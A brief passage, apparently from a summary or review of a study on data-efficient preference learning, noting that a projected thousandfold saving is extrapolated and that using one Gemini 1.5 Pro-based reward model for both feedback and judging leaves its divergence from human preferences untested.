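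The thousandfold saving expected at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the feedback and judged the final responses, so the results do not show how far its preferences differ from people's.
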